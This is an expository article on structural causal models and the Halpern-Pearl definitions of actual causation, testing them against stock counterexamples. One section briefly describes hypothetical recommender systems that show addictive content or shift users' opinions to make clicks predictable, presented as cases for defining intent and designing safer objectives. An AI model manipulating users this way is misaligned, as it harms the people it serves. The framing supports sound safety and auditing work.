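# Causal-model definitions of harm, intent and deception, and the counterexamples they have met

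## Structural causal models and what a definition is tested on

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the other variables and of background factors outside the model. Since about 2000, computer scientists and philosophers have used such models to define exactly what it means for an event to cause an outcome, for an action to harm somebody, for an agent to intend a result, and for one agent to deceive another. Courts and moral philosophers had mostly handled these notions by judgment. The definition of causing came first, and the other three either use it or rely on the same comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the best-known definition of causing in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. Both revisions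 were responses to stories, a few sentences long, for which the earlier version gave an answer that looked wrong.

All of this work concerns particular events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The second claim could be false even though the first is true. Philosophers call the relation between two particular events actual causation. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, notes that people usually make claims of actual causation after the fact, and that moral responsibility and legal liability depend on them, as when Suzy's parents pay for a window because her throw broke it.

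### Two throws and a bottle

Suzy and Billy may each throw a rock at a bottle, and neither ever misses. Three variables cover the story, each with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). Two background factors, u₁ and u₂, stand for whatever moods or dares lead each child to throw. The equations are:

- ST = u₁
- BT = u₂
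- BS = max(ST, BT)

So the bottle shatters if Suzy, Billy or both throw. A setting is one assignment of values to the background factors. In the setting (1, 0), Suzy throws, Billy does not, and the bottle shatters. Each of the four settings determines the value of every variable in the model. A setting does this in any model where no variable depends on itself through the others, because one can then solve the equations in order.

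The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. If somebody smashed the bottle with a hammer, it would not follow that a child had thrown a rock. A modeller represents the hammer with an intervention, which replaces the equation for BS with BS = 1 and leaves the other equations as they are. An intervention on a variable can change what lies downstream of it but nothing upstream, so ST and BT keep their values.

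The same operation is used to evaluate counterfactuals. To find what would have happened in the setting (1, 0) if Suzy had not thrown, we replace the equation for ST with ST = 0. BT is still 0, so BS = max(0, 0) = 0 and the bottle survives. Halpern writes this as [ST ← 0](BS = 0). In the setting (1, 1), the same intervention leaves BS at 1 because Billy threw too.

Often nobody knows the full setting. Suppose a witness saw Suzy throw and heard the bottle break but could not see Billy, who throws on three days out of ten whatever Suzy does. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) lists the three steps of Pearl's procedure for this situation as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means updating the probabilities of the background factors on the evidence. Suzy's rock was enough to break the bottle, so the breakage is no evidence about whether Billy threw,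 and the chance that he did stays at 0.3. Action means setting ST to 0. Prediction means solving the equations again, which gives a probability of 0.7 that the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw. Definitions of harm as an expected loss depend on this kind of calculation.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, address the worry that it is circular to define actual causation using a model that is already causal. They reply that the equations describe the results of all possible interventions, regardless of what actually happened. BS = max(ST, BT) is true whether nobody throws or both do, and it does not settle who broke the bottle. The equations can also be checked in principle, because once the modeller has chosen the variables, the facts determine which equations are correct. But Halpern and Hitchcock concede that no set of variables is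 uniquely right. Hitchcock asks at a minimum that a model yield the events that occurred and entail only true counterfactuals, and several models of one story can meet both conditions.

### The but-for test

The simplest definition of actual causation comes from the common law. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In a model, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y in a given setting if both hold in that setting and some intervention X ← x′, with x′ ≠ x, gives Y a value other than y. In the setting (1, 0), Suzy's throw meets this definition.

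Halpern and Hitchcock call the but-for test perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, but according to Hitchcock its inadequacy has been common knowledge since at least 1925. It fails in cases of overdetermination and preemption. In overdetermination, Suzy's and Billy's rocks strike a bottle at the same instant, and either would have been enough to shatter it. Neither throw is a but-for cause, though most people would call both of them causes. In preemption, Billy will throw only if Suzy does not. She throws and the bottle shatters, but her throw fails the test because Billy would have broken the bottle anyway. In a variant, Billy has also thrown, but his rock arrives after Suzy's has shattered the bottle.

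Switches make the but-for test hard to repair. A railway engineer flips a switch, sending an approaching train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin further on and the train arrives all the same. The flip is not a but-for cause of the arrival, which matches common sense. But the test depends only on whether the outcome would have happened anyway, and in the preemption story it would have too. Any definition loose enough to count Suzy's throw as a cause therefore needs some other way to exclude the engineer's flip.

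### Testing by cases

Researchers in this field test a definition by writing a story as a model, computing the verdict that follows from the definition, and comparing it with the verdict people find obvious. For example, the philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1973 that an event is a cause if a chain of but-for causes leads from it to the outcome. Hitchcock restates the idea in equations and tries it on the story in which Billy waits and throws only if Suzy doesn't (BT = 1 − ST). He adds a variable SF for Suzy's rock being in flight, with SF = ST and BS = max(SF, BT). Her throw is a but-for cause of the flight. If the rock vanished in mid-air (SF ← 0, with ST still at 1), the bottle would survive, because Billy reacts only to whether Suzy throws and so would not throw. The flight is therefore a but-for cause of the shattering, and Lewis's definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause.

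In another version of the example, Suzy throws the rock, Billy leaps up and blocks it, and the bottle stays whole. Without the throw there would have been no block, and without the block the bottle would have broken. By Lewis's definition, Suzy's throw is therefore a cause of the bottle's staying whole, which hardly anyone accepts.

| Story | But-for cause? | Lewis's chain? | Usual judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
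| Suzy alone throws | yes | yes | cause |
| Both rocks hit together | no | no | cause |
| Billy waits, ready to throw | no | yes, once the model includes the flight | cause |
| Billy's rock arrives too late | no | no | cause |
| Billy blocks the rock; the bottle stays whole | no | yes | Suzy's throw is not a cause |
| Engineer flips the switch; the train arrives | no | no, with a single variable for the track | the flip is not a cause |

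The judgments in the last column are weaker evidence than the rest, because they are mostly what an author expects readers to agree with. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people's moral beliefs affected their causal judgments, and they conclude that people can disagree about causes even when they agree on the equations.

When a case counts against a definition, its defender has four possible replies. The most straightforward is to change the definition, as Halpern and Pearl did in 2005 after Mark Hopkins and Pearl described a story in which the original definition counted loading a gun that nobody fired as a cause of a death. A defender can also change the model. If the only variables are Suzy's throw (ST), Billy's throw (BT) and the bottle shattering (BS), the equations and setting are the same whether the rocks hit together or Billy's arrives late, so no definition could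 tell the two stories apart. Halpern and Pearl therefore added variables for whose rock hits.

Sometimes the equations do not hold enough information, and the defender adds some, usually a ranking of possible situations by how typical or proper they are, called normality. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had observed that blaming a fire on the presence of oxygen makes sense only where oxygen is out of place. The last option is to reject the intuition. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, lightning and a dropped match can each be part of a cause of a forest fire, but each becomes a cause by itself when variables for how the fire came about are added to the model. When a reviewer pointed this out, Halpern kept the verdict and called it "a feature of the modified definition, not a bug", arguing that anyone who puts the mechanism in the model must care about it.

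Because four replies are available, a single counterexample rarely refutes a definition. How much it proves depends on whether the reply has support apart from the verdict it rescues. Halpern and Hitchcock try to supply that support for replies that change the model. A lawyer who argues that one gunman's bullet was the fatal one will show which side of the body it entered, which is the variable the model was missing. But if the verdict keeps changing as the modeller adds variables, opposing counsel has good reason to object to any one version. Such arguments are not proofs. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can show is that it is useful.

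### Decisions, utilities and a second agent

The bottle model does not represent what Suzy wants or knows, and a definition of harm or intent needs at least one of these. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a structural causal influence model, in which some variables are decisions and some are utilities. Utilities are numbers, and the agent's task is to maximize their expected total. A decision has no equation until the agent picks one. That equation is the agent's policy, which maps what the agent observes to what it does, and the arrows into the decision show what it observes. Once the policy is fixed, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before.

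In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe a recommender system that infers whether a user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability one half, and then shows comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content matches the preference or is addictive. The system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Always matching the preference and always showing addictive content are both optimal policies, since each scores 1 every time. They differ under an intervention that replaces the user's equation with that of someone whom addictive content does not tempt. The matching policy then still scores 1, while the addictive one drops to 0.

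A structural causal model can describe the world as it is or as an agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues use a model of the world as the agent believes it to be for the agent's intentions, since these depend on its beliefs, and a model of the actual world to infer intentions from observed behaviour.

The model becomes a structural causal game when it has several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), for instance, turns a one-agent model of deterrence into a game by making the adversary a second agent with its own decision and utility. Solving a game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

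Hammond and colleagues illustrate the idea with a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, chooses whether to go to university. An automated system then makes the hiring decision with access to the worker's education but not their temperament, so the diagram has no arrow from temperament to that decision. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

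Unlike the bottle example, a counterfactual about several agents has no definite answer until somebody states whether the intervention comes before or after the agents settle on their policies. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, and take the equilibrium in which everybody goes to university and the system hires only graduates. If a worker is barred from university after the policies are fixed, the worker has no degree, gets no job and ends with 0. Hammond and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention. In a pre-policy intervention, everybody knows about the bar beforehand and the system can adapt. Applicants without degrees are then as likely to be hard-working as not, so the system does better by hiring them (an average of 0.5) than by refusing them (−0.5), and the worker ends with 5.

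### Why exact definitions, and why for AI

Researchers who study AI systems often avoid words like "intends". Ward and colleagues cite one paper on manipulation that describes a system only as acting "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and another that defines lying by language models without mentioning intent, because intent is not clearly defined for such models. A definition that states a condition on a causal model and comes with a behavioural test would let an auditor make claims about intent that can be checked. The auditor would change something in the system's environment, as in the example of the user whom addictive content does not tempt, and see whether the system's behaviour changes as the definition requires.

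Designers can use the definitions before they build a system. Everitt and colleagues start from the problem of choosing an objective that leads to safe and fair behaviour. Their example is a recommender that should suit its posts to a user's interests without shifting the user's opinions to make clicks more predictable. They prove that an incentive to control the user's opinion is possible if and only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the choice of posts through the opinion to the clicks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the same models to the design of the objective itself.

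A computer can also work out the verdicts, at least for a model with finitely many variables and values, though sometimes slowly. Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under his 2015 definition, the least computationally demanding of the three. In the worst case, every known method for solving such problems takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

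## Three definitions of actual causation and the cases that changed them

All three Halpern–Pearl definitions apply the but-for test in circumstances other than the actual ones. If two children throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it, neither throw is a but-for cause, but each would have been if the other child had not thrown. The definitions differ in which circumstances they allow. *Causes and Explanations* (2001) allowed almost any and added a condition to exclude the misleading ones. Halpern and Pearl tightened that condition in a longer 2005 paper of the same title. Halpern dropped the condition in 2015 and allowed far fewer circumstances to begin with.

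### The conditions

Write X = x for the candidate cause and φ for the outcome. X can be one variable or several together, and φ can be any statement about the values of the variables. In a given model and setting, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true.
- AC2: φ depends on X = x in a sense that differs from version to version.
- AC3: no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

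AC1 excludes events that never happened. AC3 excludes candidate causes with unnecessary parts, so if dropping a match caused a fire, "dropping the match and sneezing" does not also count as a cause.

Because φ can be a compound statement, the definitions can separate claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning burns it down in June. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett found it unacceptable to call the rain a cause of the fire. For Halpern and Pearl, the rain is a cause of "there is a fire in June" but not of "there is a fire in May or June".

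In the original version of AC2, we sort all the variables that have equations into two groups. Z contains X and the variables through which X is supposed to bring about φ, and W contains the others. X = x satisfies AC2 if, for some way of sorting them, we can find another value x′ for X and some values w for the variables in W such that:

- (a) [X ← x′, W ← w](φ is false)
- (b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*](φ is true) for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the values those variables actually had

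Clause (a) is the but-for test in the circumstances w, which can include values that the variables never had. By itself, it counts too many things as causes. Even if Billy's rock arrives after Suzy's has broken the bottle, Billy's throw would pass the test if we supposed that Suzy had not thrown. Clause (b) prevents this by requiring that, with X back at its actual value, the outcome occurs in the circumstances w and still occurs when any of the variables in Z are also put back to their actual values. The idea is that an imagined change may remove whatever hides the effect of X, but may not interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome.

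The updated version leaves (a) alone and strengthens (b):

- (bᵘ) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*](φ is true) for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

So the outcome must also occur when we make only some of the imagined changes and let the other variables in W follow their equations.

The modified version has a single clause:

- (aᵐ) for some set W of variables and some x′, [X ← x′, W ← w*](φ is false), where w* stands for the values that the variables in W actually had

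Here we may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Clause (b) is no longer needed, because if X and everything in W have their actual values, we are back in the actual situation, where φ is true. In all three versions, the witness consists of the set W, its values and x′.

The restriction to actual values predates 2015. Halpern and Pearl considered "freezing" variables in 2001, noted that clause (b) would then hold automatically, and decided against it because they thought it would miss genuine causes. Pearl's 2000 book, which according to Hitchcock contains the first of his three definitions, had made roughly the same distinction. There, an event was an actual cause if the outcome depended on it with the other variables at their actual values, and only a contributory cause if some of those values had to change.

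### Suzy's rock and Billy's

Suzy and Billy both throw, and Suzy's rock arrives first. The refined model adds the variables SH (Suzy's rock hits) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle), with these equations:

- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

Five situations are enough to work out the verdicts.

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
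| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws, and we hold BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's throw is a cause under the original definition, as we can see by putting BT in W and setting it to 0. If Suzy does not throw either, the bottle survives, so clause (a) holds. If she does throw, the bottle shatters. SH and BH then already have their actual values, so restoring them changes nothing and clause (b) holds too.

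The corresponding witness for Billy's throw puts ST in W and sets it to 0. Clause (a) holds, because the bottle survives if neither child throws. Clause (b) fails. The bottle shatters if only Billy throws, but it must also shatter when BH is restored to its actual value of 0, and then it survives. No other witness works. Billy's throw can affect the bottle only through BH, so BH has to be in Z. Clause (a) then needs SH to be 0, and SH is still 0 in clause (b) because Billy's throw has no influence on it. The bottle therefore survives when BH is restored to 0. The updated definition has a stricter clause (b), so Billy's throw fails there as well, while Suzy's still passes.

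The argument is shorter under the modified definition. If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we set BT to 0 instead, SH stays at 1 and the bottle shatters whatever we hold fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause. The arguments under the original and modified definitions both depend on the last line of the table, in which Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses. That case rules out Billy's throw as a cause under the original definition and makes Suzy's throw a cause under the modified one. The case is odd because Billy never misses in the story, but none of the three definitions excludes odd cases unless we add normality.

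One could object that including SH and BH builds the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl reject another fix, a three-valued BS that records whose rock broke the bottle, because it "borders on cheating". To meet the objection, they also give a model indexed by time, in which the same two equations apply at every moment i and do not distinguish Suzy's rock from Billy's. A rock hits if somebody throws one at that moment and the bottle is not yet broken, Hᵢ = min(Tᵢ, 1 − BSᵢ₋₁), and the bottle is broken if it was broken before or has just been hit, BSᵢ = max(BSᵢ₋₁, Hᵢ). Suzy throws at time 1 and Billy at time 2, and the verdicts are the same as before. The model also counts against the idea that a cause must at least hasten its effect. Suzy's throw is a cause of Joe's being unable to drink from the bottle on Tuesday night, although without it Billy's rock would have left him unable to drink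 at the same time.

Halpern and Pearl use a small election to show why clause (b) cannot simply require every variable in Z to keep its actual value. Two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote to pass. A machine records the total, M = V₁ + V₂, and P = 1 if M is at least 1. To show that the first vote is a cause, we suppose that the second voter voted against the measure, which lowers M from 2 to 1. Clause (b) allows this as long as P does not change. If M had to stay at 2, neither vote would be a cause by itself, although the two together would be. Under an earlier definition of Pearl's, based on what he called a causal beam, nothing in this example counts as a cause.

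### The gun that nobody fired

In the story by Hopkins and Pearl that led to the 2005 change, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun:

D = max(min(A, B), C)

In the actual case, A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and the prisoner dies. C's shot is a but-for cause of the death. Loading the gun should not count as a cause, because that gun was never fired.

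Under the original definition, however, A's loading the gun is a cause of the prisoner's death. The witness has B and C in W, with B set to 1 and C to 0. With those settings, the prisoner lives if A does not load the gun, which satisfies clause (a), and dies if A does, which satisfies clause (b). The witness adds a shot that B never fired and removes the one that killed the prisoner.

Under the updated definition, we must also test these changes separately. If we set C to 0 and leave B at its actual value of 0, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so (bᵘ) fails. Every witness fails in the same way, because A's action matters only when B is 1 and C is 0, and neither is the actual value. The modified definition gives the same result in one step. Whether B and C are held at their actual values of 0 and 1 or either is left alone, A's action makes no difference to whether the prisoner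 dies.

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, argues that the update may have been unnecessary. Suppose we add a variable F for B's firing a loaded gun, with F = min(A, B) and D = max(F, C). F was actually 0. If F is in W, A cannot affect D. If F is in Z, clause (b) of the original definition requires the outcome to survive when we restore F to 0, and with C also at 0 it does not. So A's loading is no longer a cause under the original definition either. Halpern proves that we can always add variables to a model so that the original definition will do. The extra variable seems fair here, since an investigator would first ask whether B fired a loaded gun. But somebody has to think of adding it, and the updated definition gives the right verdict without it.

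### A lamp and an election

Clause (bᵘ) requires us to consider making only some of the changes in the witness. This adds nothing when the witness contains just one change, because leaving it out brings us back to what actually happened. The next counterexamples rely on this limitation.

The philosopher Brad Weslake described a lamp with three switches, A, B and C, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position:

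L = 1 if A = B or B = C or A = C, and otherwise L = 0

Suppose that A = 1, B = −1 and C = −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, and A, which matches neither, seems irrelevant. But if B had been 1, with C still at −1, the lamp would be off when A = 0, because all three switches would differ, and on when A = 1, because A would match B. A = 1 is therefore a cause under the original definition, and also under the updated one, since B is the only other switch we moved.

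Under the modified definition, we cannot move B when testing whether A = 1 is a cause. If B and C stay in their actual positions, the lamp is on whatever position A is in, so A = 1 is not a cause. Moving only B to 0 turns the lamp off, as does moving only C to 0, so the actual positions of B and C are both but-for causes.

In Jonathan Livengood's counterexample, candidate A beats candidate B in an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the original and updated definitions, each of the 17 votes is a cause of A's victory. This is because if seven of the other votes for A had gone to B, A would have won by 10 to 9, and switching the vote in question as well would have made A lose. The two votes for B are not causes, because those voters' only alternative was to vote for A.

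Adding a third candidate, C, who receives no votes makes the two votes for B causes of A's victory. The witness moves eight of A's voters to C, which makes the count 9 for A, 2 for B and 8 for C. If one of B's supporters then votes for C, A and C tie at 9 and A does not win. If that person votes for B instead, A wins. The updated definition also requires that A still win when only some of the eight voters move, and the witness meets this requirement because A then wins by more.

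Under the modified definition, we cannot change other people's votes to create a close race. No single vote is a cause, because A wins comfortably without it. Any group of eight votes for A is a cause, because if all eight had gone to B, B would have won by 10 to 9, while seven would not have been enough. Adding C to the ballot does not change this. If k of A's voters defect, A has 17 − k votes and no rival can have more than k + 2, even if B's supporters also switch, so A still wins unless k is at least 8. Eight defectors are enough without any of B's supporters, so AC3 rules out any larger group.

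In both examples, the verdicts of the older definitions depend on values that variables could have had but did not. AC1 to AC3 do not specify how many positions a switch should have or how many names should be on a ballot, so the modeller has a good deal of power over the verdict. Halpern had answered Weslake's example by changing the model, arguing that the equation for the lamp fits two stories. The lamp comes on because two switches match in Weslake's story, and because at least one position is empty in the other. When A = 1, B = −1 and C = −1, no switch is at 0, so the second story also fits this case, and it now seems reasonable to say that switch A helped turn the lamp on.

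Extra variables separate the two stories. For Weslake's story, we can add a variable for each position that is 1 if two or more switches are in it. The witness that made A = 1 a cause relied on a match at position 1 that never occurred, so when clause (b) restores that variable to 0, the lamp goes off and A = 1 is not a cause even under the original definition. For the other story, we can add a variable for each position that is 1 if the position is empty. If we move A to 0 and hold the variable for position 1 at its actual value of 0 (not empty), every position counts as occupied, the lamp is off, and A = 1 is a cause even under the modified definition. Once the mechanism is in the model, all the versions can give the intuitive answer for either story. When it is left out, the older definitions count too much as a cause, and the modified one may count too little. By 2015 Halpern had come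 to think that repairing the model was not always a satisfactory answer, and this was part of his case for changing the definition again.

### What the 2015 version costs

Lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match. Either would have been enough to burn the forest down:

FF = max(L, MD), with L = 1 and MD = 1

Under the original and updated definitions, the lightning is a cause because we can suppose that there was no match, and the match is a cause because we can suppose that there was no lightning. The modified definition allows neither supposition. With the match dropped, as it was, the forest burns with or without lightning, so the lightning is not a cause. Likewise, the match is not a cause. Setting both L and MD to 0 prevents the fire, but setting only one of them to 0 does not, so L = 1 and MD = 1 together are a cause. Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.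 He and Pearl had refused in 2001 to restrict themselves to actual values because of cases like this one.

One argument for the new verdict is that the modified definition distinguishes the first case from one in which the forest burns only when both the lightning and the match are present. In that second case, the equation is FF = min(L, MD), and the lightning and the match are each but-for causes. The older definitions give the same answer in both cases. Halpern also suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense. If this were always so, the revision would change only the vocabulary.

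Another of Halpern's examples, from Clark Glymour and others, shows that this is not always so. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay by the campfire (0) or go on a round-up (1). If the first two agree, they decide. If the last four agree and the first person disagrees with them, the first person decides. Otherwise the majority does. The votes are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so they go on the round-up. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes are the causes. The older definitions count all five votes as causes, including the three to stay. Under the modified definition, only the first vote is a cause by itself.

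But if the second and third votes are both reversed, the votes become 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Neither special rule applies, so the majority decides and everyone stays by the fire. If only one of the two is reversed, the round-up still goes ahead. The second and third votes are therefore a joint cause, and by the same reasoning so are the second and fourth, and the second and fifth. If parts of causes count as causes, the three people who voted to stay are again causes of the round-up. If they don't, neither the second vote here nor the lightning in the forest example is a cause. Halpern gets the verdict he wants by adding variables that record which rule decided the outcome.

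A pollution case shows what this means for liability. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, each is a cause under the older definitions and part of a cause under the modified one. If it takes 80, A is a but-for cause, but B is not a cause under the modified definition, since A's 100 kilograms were enough. Under the older definitions, B is a cause if A could have dumped 50 kilograms, because B's 60 would then have made the difference, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. According to Halpern, the aim in law is typically to hold B to be a contributing cause. The modified definition does not give that result, and the older ones make it depend on what else A could have dumped, which is a bad reason to count B as a cause. He proposes handling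 the case with degrees of blame, which take into account what a company knew about how much others were likely to dump.

Rosenberg and Glymour, in their review of *Actual Causality*, Halpern's 2016 book, have a harsher example. A gang leader orders an obedient follower to join him in a murder. Both shoot at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Let X be the leader's shot, Y the follower's and Z the victim's death:

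- Y = X
- Z = max(X, Y)

If the leader does not shoot, neither does the follower, and the victim lives, so the leader's shot is a but-for cause. The follower's shot is not a cause, because the leader's would have killed the victim anyway. It isn't part of a cause either, since any group of events that makes a difference has to include the leader's shot, which makes a difference by itself. This doesn't change if the follower obeys only with some probability, because whenever he does shoot, his shot is still not a cause.

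Rosenberg and Glymour allow that this is the right answer for a machine, where X is a component stuck at 1 and an engineer wants to know which part to replace, but they find it "morally intolerable" for a murder trial. They report that Halpern accepts the answer. The follower's shot is a cause under the original and updated definitions, as setting X to 0 in the witness shows. The modified definition therefore gets this case wrong where its predecessors got it right, so the revisions did not improve the definition in every case.

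A defender can again add variables. In the forest fire example, Halpern adds one for lightning alone, one for the match alone and one for both together, and the forest burns if any of them is 1. In the actual case, only the variable for both is 1. If we hold the other two at 0 and remove the lightning, the forest survives, so lightning becomes a cause by itself. Three corresponding variables, for the leader alone, the follower alone and both, make the follower's shot a cause of the victim's death.

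The choice of added variables matters a great deal, though. Halpern also considers a modeller who cares only about whether the lightning was a cause, and so adds just the variable for the match alone, N = min(MD, 1 − L), with FF = max(L, N). Lightning is now a cause, and the match is not even part of one. Halpern again replies that the modeller must care about the mechanism, but then the arsonist is cleared because of a choice about what to represent. The equations are also those of the rock-throwing model, with lightning in place of Suzy's rock and the match in place of Billy's late one. The story of the fire gives no indication that the lightning got there first, so this defence seems weaker than it was for the gun loader, whose extra variable recorded a fact that an investigator would need.

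### What the versions have in common

The 2001 and 2005 papers and Halpern's 2015 paper all concede that it is hard to argue that any one definition is the right one. But Halpern can prove how the versions relate to each other.

Every but-for cause of an outcome is a cause under all three definitions (his Proposition 2.2). The proof takes W to be empty. Clause (a) is then the ordinary but-for test, and clause (b) holds because returning X to its actual value restores the actual situation. The definitions can therefore disagree only in cases where the but-for test fails.

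By his Theorem 2.3, any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two. The forest fire illustrates the proof. Lightning and the match are a joint cause under the modified definition. To show that lightning is a cause under the original one, we move the match into W and set it to 0. Without lightning, the forest then doesn't burn, which gives clause (a). If it also didn't burn with lightning, removing the match alone would have prevented the fire, and AC3 would have excluded lightning from the joint cause. So the forest burns with lightning, as clause (b) requires. The general proof uses the same argument to cover the restored variables in Z and, for the updated definition, the subsets of W.

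The updated definition differs from the original only in its stricter clause (b), so any single event that is a cause under the updated definition is also a cause under the original. Together with the theorem, this means that the two revisions could remove single events from the list of causes, or reduce them to parts of causes, but could not add any.

| Candidate cause | Original | Updated | Modified |
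|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, which hits first | cause | cause | cause |
| Billy's throw, which arrives late | no | no | no |
| Loading the gun that nobody fired | cause | no | no |
| Switch A, which matches no other | cause | cause | no |
| A vote for B, with C on the ballot | cause | cause | no |
| Lightning, when the match was enough | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| A vote to stay by the campfire | cause | cause | part of a cause |
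| The obedient follower's shot | cause | cause | no |

Lewis's chains make causation transitive, but none of these versions does. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Ned Hall, Billy is ill and a doctor treats him on Monday. Tuesday's doctor would have treated him if Monday's had not, and two doses would have killed him. Monday's treatment is a cause of Billy not being treated on Tuesday, which is a cause of his being alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment is not a cause of his being alive, since without it he would have been ill for longer but still survived. Halpern and Pearl show this for their own definitions, and by Theorem 2.3 it must hold for the modified one too.

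The versions also differ in how hard it is to check a claim. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that a cause under the original definition is always a single event. The 2005 paper said the same of the updated definition, but Halpern reports that he later found this to be false. Testing a single event under the original definition means finding a witness and then checking clause (b) for every subset of Z. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Checking is harder still under the updated definition, because we must also check that no smaller group of events would do.

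Under the modified definition, a given witness can be checked by solving the equations once, so deciding whether a single event is a cause is only NP-complete. Halpern shows that finding the witness is hard by turning a standard puzzle, whether a logical formula can be made true, into a question about causes. Each of the formula's variables, X₁ to Xₙ, copies the value of another variable, X₀, and Y is 1 if X₀ is 1 and the formula is true. In the actual setting everything is 0. To test whether X₀ = 0 is a cause of Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1, and the other variables change to 1 except for those we hold at 0. Choosing which ones to hold is the same as choosing which variables in the formula to make false, so X₀ = 0 is a cause exactly when some choice makes the formula true. For joint causes we also have to rule out every smaller group, which makes the problem D₁ᵖ-complete, still less complex than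 under the other two definitions. In a model with 30 variables besides the cause and the outcome, trying every set of variables to hold fixed would mean checking about a billion sets.

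## How the choice of variables and defaults changes the verdict

AC1 to AC3 apply to a given model. Halpern answered some counterexamples, such as the lamp, by changing the model instead of the definition. A critic may fairly ask when such a change corrects a mistake and when it only produces the verdict somebody wanted. The railway switch is a good test because the literature contains three models of it, and the verdict depends on which one we use.

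### One switch, three models

Let F be 1 if the engineer flips the switch, which sends the train right instead of left, and let A be 1 if the train arrives. In the actual case, both are 1. The simplest model uses one variable for the track the train takes, and A is 1 on either track. Changing F or the track does not change A, so the flip is not a cause of the arrival under any version of the definition. Halpern and Hitchcock criticize this model because it cannot represent a train that fails to arrive.

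They prefer a model with two further variables, LB and RB, for whether something blocks the left or the right track. The train arrives if the track it takes is clear, and in fact both were clear. The original and updated definitions now make the flip a cause of the arrival, because they let us suppose that the left track is blocked, in which case the train arrives only if the engineer flips the switch. The modified definition does not let us block a track that was clear, so the flip is not a cause. Halpern regards the problem as gone, but it has not gone completely. If we undo the flip and also block the left track, the train does not arrive, while either change alone makes no difference. The flip and the clear left track are therefore a joint cause, and the flip is part of a cause, just as the lightning was in the forest fire.

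The philosopher Ned Hall used variables for "went left" and "went right":

- LT = 1 − F
- RT = F
- A = max(LT, RT)

If we hold LT at its actual value of 0 and set F to 0, the train is on neither track and does not arrive, so the flip is now a cause under all three definitions.

| Model and actual case | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable for the track; the train arrives | no | no | no |
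| "Left blocked", "right blocked"; both clear, the train arrives | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| "Left blocked", "right blocked"; both blocked, no arrival | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| "Went left", "went right"; the train arrives | cause | cause | cause |

Hall's equations match those of the story in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not. The right-hand track corresponds to the flight of Suzy's rock and the left-hand track to Billy's throw. Most people want to call Suzy's throw a cause but not the engineer's flip, and no definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can give both answers. Some recent work goes further and argues that nothing can distinguish preemption from switching in models this coarse.

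Halpern and Hitchcock reject Hall's variables because they are not independent. The train cannot be on both tracks at once, so an intervention that sets both LT and RT to 1 makes no sense. That is a good reason to avoid the model, but the unwanted verdict that the flip is a cause does not depend on this combination. The witness for that verdict puts the train on neither track, which is possible if it derails at the switch.

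### Two stories with one equation

Halpern used a general method when he told two stories about the lamp. If two stories have the same equations but different events seem to be the causes in each, the model needs more variables.

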